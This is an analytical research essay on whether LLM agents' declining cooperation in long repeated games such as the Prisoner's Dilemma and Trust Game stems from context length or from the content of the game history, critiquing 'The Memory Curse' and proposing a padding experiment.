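*Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) reports that the penalties of Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large generally fell over the rounds of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It attributes the fall to increasing mutual cooperation, which is consistent with agents reciprocating each other's moves. Reciprocation may be the cause, but penalties would also fall if both agents drifted back to a cooperative default.

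An agent that reciprocates should also cooperate more often after its partner cooperates than after its partner defects. Affonso calculated both rates for each model. Calculating them separately for early and late rounds would show whether the agent still responds to its partner. The difference between the rates should persist if trust is growing through learning, as long as the partner's behaviour varies, and shrink if the agent is ignoring the record. This check is weaker than using two partners, because the partner's last move is usually the easiest part of the record to use.

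A return to cooperation after betrayal also looks like forgiveness. Fontana and colleagues define forgiving as a propensity to cooperate again after an opponent's defection, and Llama 2's late cooperation would fit that definition. They avoided this confusion by measuring the trait with only ten rounds of history in the prompt.

If an agent uses the record to decide when to forgive, it should forgive after its partner's behaviour changes. In a game in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), players choose numbers, and lower numbers are more cooperative. The researchers had the partner jump to 5.625 in round 6, and the agent answered with 5.0. When the partner dropped to 2.5 in round 7, the agent went back to 3.75. The timing suggests that the agent was responding to the partner's more cooperative choice. Models don't always forgive this quickly. *Playing repeated games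 with Large Language Models* (2023), by Akata, Schulz and colleagues, paired GPT-4 with a partner that defects once and then cooperates. Fontana and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models can be particularly unforgiving.

To test forgiveness late in a run, researchers could have a partner defect until round 60, then cooperate in half the games and keep defecting in the rest. A forgiving agent would cooperate more in the games where its partner switched than in the others. An agent reverting to its default would cooperate more in both groups of games, at about the same rate.

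### Convergence and settled norms

Agents that run on the same model share its default, so they may become more alike as each makes less use of its own experience. Suppose two agents both have a default cooperation rate of 10 per cent, but one's history favours cooperating and the other's favours defecting. With $r$ at 0.95, they choose different actions in 95 per cent of rounds. With $r$ at 0.40, they differ in 46 per cent of rounds, and if both ignore the evidence, they differ in 18 per cent. In that last case they would also mostly defect, which is the equilibrium of a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, without having worked out what the equilibrium is.

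*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that groups of three agents converged on similar, mostly uncooperative choices over ten rounds. Ten rounds are probably too few for context length to be the cause. In a 500-round game, though, the same pattern could mean either that the agents were learning to play an equilibrium or that they had fallen back on a default. Changing the payoffs to move the equilibrium could distinguish the two, because agents that are learning should converge on different choices, while agents that have fallen back on a default should choose much as they did before.

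A stable pattern late in a run may have been there from the start. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had groups of four agents play a ten-round game in which each agent decides how much to pay into a shared pot. The agents ran on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. People's contributions typically decline over the rounds, but the agents' contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size. Teo concludes that the models pick a level of play to suit the type of game and don't adjust it in response to what others do.

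Researchers may also mistake steady cooperation in a group for a social norm. A learned norm should depend on the group's history, so groups that start differently may settle on different rules, and members should react when someone breaks them. If the agents are only showing their default behaviour, every group running on the same model should end up behaving in roughly the same way, and violations should have little effect.

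High cooperation is weak evidence of a norm. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) told agents that their partners, which had no memory, would change between rounds. People cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time in this kind of game, while several open models exceeded 80 per cent. The agents had no lasting partner to build a norm with, so much of their cooperation probably came from their default behaviour.

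### Defection near the end

An agent that defects near an announced last round changes its strategy late, but doing so takes reasoning more than learning. If researchers announce 200 rounds instead of 100, this change should come about 100 rounds later, and if they announce no end, it should disappear. A change caused by the growing record of past rounds should come at about the same round whatever the researchers announce.

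Gemini 3 Pro showed clear end-game defection in Affonso's games. It cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time in every round up to the ninth, then never in the tenth. The records in those two rounds differ by a single line, so their length can't explain the drop. The model's written reasoning changed at the same point, from words such as "trust" and "reputation" to "strategic" and "defect".

Other models' results are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation rate fell from nearly 100 per cent in round 1 to 56.9 per cent in round 10. End-game reasoning may explain some of this fall, but the average includes games with different partners, some of whom defected early. Long-context degradation is an unlikely cause because the record is far too short.

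Researchers can also misjudge the absence of end-game defection. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compared the models' play with the standard prediction for games with a known last round, which is defection in every round. The games lasted 15 rounds, but the prompts never said so. The second version withdrew the comparison, because the models' cooperation rates of 89 to 95 per cent up to the last round can be sensible when a player doesn't know when the game will end.

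People who play several such games often start defecting earlier in each new game, as they learn to expect defection at the end. *SODE* (2026) describes testing agents for the same kind of learning by checking whether the first defection comes in an earlier round with each new game. Degradation within a single long game gives no reason to expect this shift, as long as the record of play starts afresh each time.

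### Late changes in a ten-round window

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Chaipat, Das and Dube, 2026) is a useful comparison because its prompts never showed more than the ten latest rounds. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek played 30-round Prisoner's Dilemmas without being told when they would end. In one game, against a partner that always cooperated, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected in the remaining 23. Defecting is the most profitable reply to such a partner.

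Chaipat and colleagues tested whether the model had recognised its partner by stopping its reasoning after each sentence and measuring which partner type and which move it favoured. In one round they examined closely, the model settled on the right type about halfway through its reasoning, then switched to defection within about five sentences. Across 250 games, changes in its belief about the partner predicted changes in its intended move better than the reverse. This is much better evidence of learning than the late switch alone, which could have been a drift towards an uncooperative default.

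A smooth average can also hide such switches. If each of 100 games contains one abrupt change, but the round varies from game to game, the average cooperation rate changes gradually. In the model with evidence and a default, by contrast, the agent makes a new choice each round, so individual games would go back and forth between cooperation and defection.

Against a tit-for-tat partner, the model often changed strategy late because of a mistake. As mutual defections accumulated in the visible record, it increasingly mistook its partner for one that always defects, and its probability of defecting rose above 50 per cent. In 94.6 per cent of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with the wrong identification, it had settled on the right one earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it. It also expressed less confusion as the game went on, whether or not it had identified its partner correctly.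 The shrinking belief updates that Sobotka and colleagues measured would make such a mistake harder to correct.

The short window was part of the cause. After ten rounds of mutual defection, it contains the same record whether the partner is playing tit-for-tat, grim trigger or always defect. The full history would still show how the partner behaved before the defections began. Limiting the history to ten rounds kept Llama 2 defecting against a partner that always defected, but here it could remove the evidence the model needed to recognise a partner willing to cooperate.

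## Whether length or the content of the history drives the change

Showing an agent more rounds of a game lengthens its prompt and also gives it more evidence about its partner, so either could change its behaviour. The largest experiment on this question is in *The Memory Curse*, where Liu and colleagues varied the history from 0 to 80 rounds. Agents that saw more rounds often cooperated less, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the content of the history. Their evidence is good for the lengths they tested, but all their prompts were short, and the result may not hold for prompts so long that models use the text poorly.

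### Four games and seven models

The seven models were all open-weight, ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-OSS-120B. Two or three copies of the same model played each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games:

- In the Public Goods Game, three players each have one point, which they can keep or put into a pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and shares it equally, so a player who contributes a point gets only half a point of it back.
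- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims differ, both get the lower amount, but the lower claimant gains 2 extra points and the other loses 2. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.
- In the Trust Game, two players earn 10 points each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator can earn up to 20.

Each agent saw the actions and payoffs from the most recent rounds, with the history length setting the maximum number of rounds shown, and wrote out its reasoning before each move. In the prompt, it was told to maximise its total payoff over the long run and that each round had a 99 per cent chance of being followed by another.

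The games almost certainly ran for 500 rounds each, although the paper describes their length in two ways. Some passages describe runs of 500 rounds, while another describes games that continued with a probability of 0.99 up to a maximum of 500. Games of the second kind would last 99 rounds on average, and only 45 per cent would reach round 81, when an 80-round history is first full. Fewer than 1 per cent would reach round 500. The number of reasoning traces in the paper matches the fixed length. Seven models, four games, nine history lengths and three repeats make 756 runs, which at 500 rounds each gives the reported 378,000 traces. The agents therefore read about the 99 per cent chance in the prompt, but it didn't determine when the games stopped.

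An agent that expected many more rounds had good reason to cooperate. In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns 200 points per round if both cooperate and 100 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 300. Defecting once gains the agent 100 points, but it could then lose 100 points in each of the 99 further rounds it should expect. The prompt mentions no last round, so end-game reasoning can't explain the defections.

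### Cooperation at different history lengths

These are some of the cooperation rates, in per cent:

| Model and game | 0 rounds visible | 2 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47.4 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 42.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 3.4 | 92.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Public Goods Game | 2.9 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
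| Llama 3.3 70B, Trust Game | 0.2 | 50.8 | 32.8 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, Traveler's Dilemma | 25.9 | 88.9 | 34.7 | 8.0 |
| Mistral 7B, Trust Game | 14.5 | 37.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |

Without any history, most agents defected most of the time, but many cooperated when they could see two past rounds. Liu and colleagues report that with longer histories, cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In 15 of the 18, it fell by more than 20 percentage points between 2 and 80 visible rounds. The other three declines were smaller and all occurred with Mistral 7B, including one of only 3 points in the Trust Game.

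The effect also depends on the game. Five of the seven models cooperated in nearly every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma at every history length from 1 to 80. One of the five was GPT-OSS-120B, whose cooperation collapsed in the other three games. An experiment that used only the Prisoner's Dilemma would have found the effect in two models.

Some of the steepest declines came at very short lengths. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 84.9 per cent with three visible rounds to 36.2 per cent with five. A line of history in these prompts, such as "R1: You=A0, P2=A1 → 2.0", takes about 18 tokens, so the two extra rounds added about 36 tokens, too few for long-context degradation to plausibly explain the drop.

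The cooperation rates are averages over whole runs, so they don't show whether agents changed late in a run. The paper's two averages of points give some indication. One counts every round equally, and the other gives each round 1 per cent less weight than the one before, so the first 100 rounds carry 64 per cent of the weight. With 80 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 114 points per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma by the first measure and 134 by the second. Those figures are consistent with about 150 points per round in the first 100 rounds and 104 in the rest, barely more than the score for mutual defection. The three runs varied widely, but the model probably cooperated less as they went on. From round 81, each new round pushes the oldest one out of the prompt, so the prompt stops growing and any later change can't come from a lengthening context.

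Liu and colleagues suggest that long histories prolong old conflicts. A defection leaves the prompt after two more rounds if only two rounds are visible, but if 80 are visible it stays for 80, along with every retaliation that followed. In the Trust Game, Gemma 3 12B with two visible rounds cooperated in round 3 to break a run of defections. With 80 visible rounds, it defected in round 256 after observing that its partner always defected.

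The variation between runs fits this account. In the Traveler's Dilemma with 20 visible rounds, Gemma's average cooperation rate was 68.6 per cent, with a standard deviation of 41.4 across three runs. This spread suggests that some runs stayed cooperative almost throughout while another stopped cooperating early.

The word counts in the paper are weaker evidence. As histories grew from 2 to 80 rounds, GPT-OSS-20B used 57 per cent fewer words such as "trust" and "mutual", while words such as "betray" and "risk" became slightly less common. Liu and colleagues read this as a loss of cooperative intent, but an agent that is about to defect for any reason will write less about cooperation. They also compared forward-looking words with words meant to show that the agent was following history, but the second list includes "pattern" and "consistently". An agent that correctly described its partner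 as consistently cooperative would therefore count as following history.

### Replacing the record with invented cooperation

To separate content from length, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt and changed what they said. In the Trust Game, they replaced the 78 oldest rounds with invented ones in which both players cooperated, and left only the last two real rounds. They also tried keeping more of the real rounds. The table shows these results beside the ordinary runs with short histories, with cooperation rates in per cent:

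| Model | 2 real rounds | 2 real and 78 invented | 40 real rounds | 40 real and 40 invented | 80 real rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.8 | 97.4 | 8.3 | 31.6 | 6.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45.0 | 87.9 | 3.6 | 11.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51.2 | 84.0 | 11.8 | 10.6 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 36.3 | 3.7 | 13.5 | 3.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8 | 45.4 | 38.3 | 28.5 | 34.8 |

With 80 rounds in the prompt, Llama 3.3 cooperated 6.9 per cent of the time when the history was real and 97.4 per cent when it was mostly invented. An 80-round prompt therefore doesn't prevent cooperation. Part of the difference comes from feedback, because agents that cooperate in response to the invented rounds soon produce cooperative real rounds too.

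The result also rules out the explanation that Llama 3.3 defected because it ignored the long record and fell back on its default behaviour. With no history, the model almost never cooperated in the Trust Game, so ignoring the record would also have led it to defect. But an agent that ignored the record would act much the same with either one, and Llama 3.3's cooperation rate differed by 90 points between the two. Mistral's differed by only 11 points, so Mistral may have made little use of the record.

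A second version of the control compares two histories of the Traveler's Dilemma, each with 78 invented rounds. In the first, every invented round was fully cooperative. The second mixed full cooperation and full defection in proportions based on the original play. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8 per cent of the time with the first history and 3.1 per cent with the second, while Mistral cooperated 52.4 and 28.8 per cent of the time. Both Llama models cooperated almost every time with either. Since both histories were invented and equally long, this is the clearest evidence that content can change an agent's behaviour at a fixed length.

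The control doesn't establish Liu and colleagues' further conclusion that length isn't the cause of the decline, because the invented rounds are strong evidence that the partner can be trusted. All five models cooperated more when the prompt contained two real and 78 invented rounds than when it contained only the two real ones. If the longer prompt had made the agents slightly less cooperative, the false evidence could easily have hidden that effect.

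Mistral's results could reflect an effect of length. Adding 40 invented cooperative rounds before 40 real ones lowered its cooperation rate from 38.3 to 28.5 per cent, and there were smaller drops when the prompt had 10 or 20 real rounds. Mistral may have used the longer record less well. The effect could also be one of content, because Mistral may have cooperated less with a partner that appeared to have stopped cooperating than with one that never cooperated much. The real rounds also came from different games, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

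### Pairing short memories with long ones

Liu and colleagues also paired two copies of the same agent in the Trust Game, one that saw two rounds of history and one that saw 80. In all five models tested, the agent with the short memory cooperated more, by 10 to 28 percentage points, even though it had the less cooperative partner. Llama 4 Scout cooperated 32.3 per cent of the time with the short memory and 4.2 per cent with the long one. However, the agent with the short memory was player 1 in the reported games, and the Trust Game's payoffs depend on the player's role, so part of the gap may come from the role.

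Results were mixed in the Public Goods Game, where every player has the same payoffs. When one GPT-OSS-20B agent with a short memory joined two with long memories, the short-memory agent cooperated 37.7 per cent of the time and the long-memory agents 5.0 per cent. With Llama 4 Scout, the gap was less than a percentage point, and mixed groups cooperated more than groups in which every agent saw two rounds, so a single agent with a long memory doesn't always reduce cooperation among the others.

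These pairings show that the visible history affects the agent that reads it, apart from any effect on its partner. They don't separate the effect of length from the effect of content, because the agent with the long memory had both a longer prompt and more evidence.

### Removing the written reasoning

Agents often cooperated more when the prompt asked for a move without any reasoning. With 80 visible rounds, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations, equal in seven and lower in four. The most extreme case was Llama 3.3 in the Trust Game, which cooperated in every round without reasoning and in 6.9 per cent of rounds with it. Gemma went the other way in the Public Goods Game, with no cooperation without reasoning and 53.0 per cent with it.

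Reasoning usually helps a model search a long text. If these agents had defected because they couldn't find or combine the relevant rounds, reasoning should have made them defect less. Instead, it tended to lower cooperation, which is some evidence that the agents were reading the record and acting on it.

However, the comparison is flawed because the version of Llama 3.3 that didn't reason cooperated from the start, so its record contained no defections. Its perfect score doesn't show that it would cooperate with a partner who had defected. To test that, researchers would have to give both versions the same record of defections.

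The results without reasoning also look odd at three visible rounds. Gemma's cooperation rate in the Public Goods Game was zero with two visible rounds, 79.2 per cent with three and zero again with five. The rate with three is close to its rate with reasoning, 71.0 per cent, and several other models show a similar jump at the same length. The three-round condition may have used the wrong prompt. Such an error wouldn't affect the results with 80 rounds.

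### Training a model to look ahead

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 1,751 pieces of reasoning from the Public Goods Game, chosen because they focused on future rounds and long-term benefits. With 80 visible rounds, the model's cooperation rate in that game rose from 50.3 to 99.9 per cent. It also rose in games that were not in the training data, from 34.8 to 100 per cent in the Trust Game and from 16.6 to 95.9 per cent in the Traveler's Dilemma.

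They selected the examples by style of reasoning, not by final move, but 98 per cent of the examples in that style ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned simply to cooperate. Games between the trained model and a partner that keeps defecting would distinguish foresight from unconditional cooperation, but the paper reports none. A second model trained on equally cooperative examples without the forward-looking reasoning would also help.

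*SODE* includes a comparison of the kind missing here. It added a reminder to the prompt that maximising the payoff in one round may not give the highest total over the game. Agents then played 30 rounds against either generous partners or partners designed to exploit them. With the reminder, Qwen3-8B kept cooperating with generous partners and still quickly stopped cooperating with exploitative ones, and the gap between its cooperation rates with the two grew from 53 to 80 points. The reminder made almost no difference to Llama 3.1 8B. So looking ahead can make an agent more selective about which partners it cooperates with, but whether it did so for Mistral is unknown.

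### Whether the retaliation was a mistake

An agent that sees its partner defect for 80 rounds and defects in return is using its evidence sensibly. The term "memory curse" refers to the harm to both players, who would earn more if they forgot, and doesn't imply that either agent has misread anything.

Never trying to restore cooperation is harder to defend. Suppose two agents in the Trust Game are stuck in mutual defection and earn 4 points each per round. An agent that cooperates once loses at most 4 points. If this persuades its partner to cooperate for the rest of the game, the agent gains 6 points in each of the 99 further rounds it expects, or 594 points in total. The attempt is therefore worth making if its chance of success is above about 0.7 per cent. After 80 rounds of defection, an agent might reasonably think the chance is even lower, especially if its partner is reading the same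 record. It might also need several attempts. To judge the agents' play, we would need to know how their partners responded to such offers.

The direction of the change also does not reveal its cause. In Fontana and colleagues' test, a longer history made Llama 2 more cooperative despite evidence against cooperating, while most of the defecting agents in *The Memory Curse* seem to have followed the evidence.

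### How short the prompts were

Eighty lines of history in this format take about 1,400 tokens. Liu and colleagues cut fine-tuning inputs at 3,072 tokens, and 99 per cent of the training examples fit within that limit. Such a history would need more than 5,000 rounds to reach 100,000 tokens.

Other game experiments use short prompts too. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), two agents running on Llama 3.3 70B played a game in which every prompt contained the complete history. The prompts averaged 3,586 tokens, with a maximum of 6,196. By comparison, the small model that Du and colleagues tested with blank spaces as filler lost much of its accuracy at 7,500 tokens or more.

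The control in *The Memory Curse* therefore provides little evidence about an agent with 100,000 tokens of messages, tool results and reasoning in its context. Such an agent could be both reacting to real defections and reading its record badly, and the two effects could push its behaviour in the same direction or in opposite directions.

### The missing padding experiment

Separating length from evidence requires changing one while holding the other fixed. With 2 and 80 rounds as the two amounts of evidence, there are four possible prompts:

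| Evidence | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | The last 2 rounds | The last 2 rounds and neutral padding |
| 80 rounds | An accurate summary of 80 rounds | All 80 rounds |

The main experiment in *The Memory Curse* compares a prompt containing two rounds of history with one containing 80, so the length of the text and the amount of evidence change together. Adding neutral text to the two-round prompt would test the effect of length alone. Replacing the 80 rounds with a short summary would remove most of the text while keeping most of the evidence, though a summary can lose the order of events.

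Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran a similar test outside games, using conversations in which a user revealed a task bit by bit, such as a mathematics problem or a program to write. They replayed the user's messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". In 264 conversations, this raised the average score by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply, the gain was 0.068, so it was the content of the old replies rather than their length that had lowered the scores.

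The five models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, so the result isn't confined to small or old models. But Li and colleagues limited replies to 1,000 tokens, which kept the histories fairly short. A repeated word is also easy to ignore, like the filler in Arike and colleagues' goal-drift test.

No one seems to have published a padding test in a social game, though one could easily have been missed. The closest is Ye and colleagues' comparison of tables with sentences, which presented the same evidence in both formats but covered only ten rounds and added little text.

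A good test would give agents a fixed history and ask for a single decision, instead of letting them keep playing. When two copies of a model play each other, they can react to each other's small changes until the difference is large, so a slight effect of length on each decision could look like a collapse in cooperation. Ye and colleagues found that reformatting GPT-5.2's character description changed its cooperation rate by an average of 27 points against scripted partners, but by 75 points when it played a copy of itself.

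The records should include both cooperative and uncooperative partners. Researchers would lengthen the same records to 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 tokens by adding unrelated but realistic text, such as routine reports between rounds. If length matters, the gap between the cooperation rates with the two kinds of partner should shrink as the text grows, but if only content matters, the gap should stay the same.

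The experiment could be small. Comparing a short and a long record for each of the two kinds of partner takes four conditions. With 400 different records in each condition and cooperation rates near 20 and 80 per cent, the standard error of a change in the gap would be about 4 points, which is small enough to detect a change of 10 points fairly reliably. The experiment would need 1,600 decisions in total, compared with the 378,000 rounds in *The Memory Curse*.
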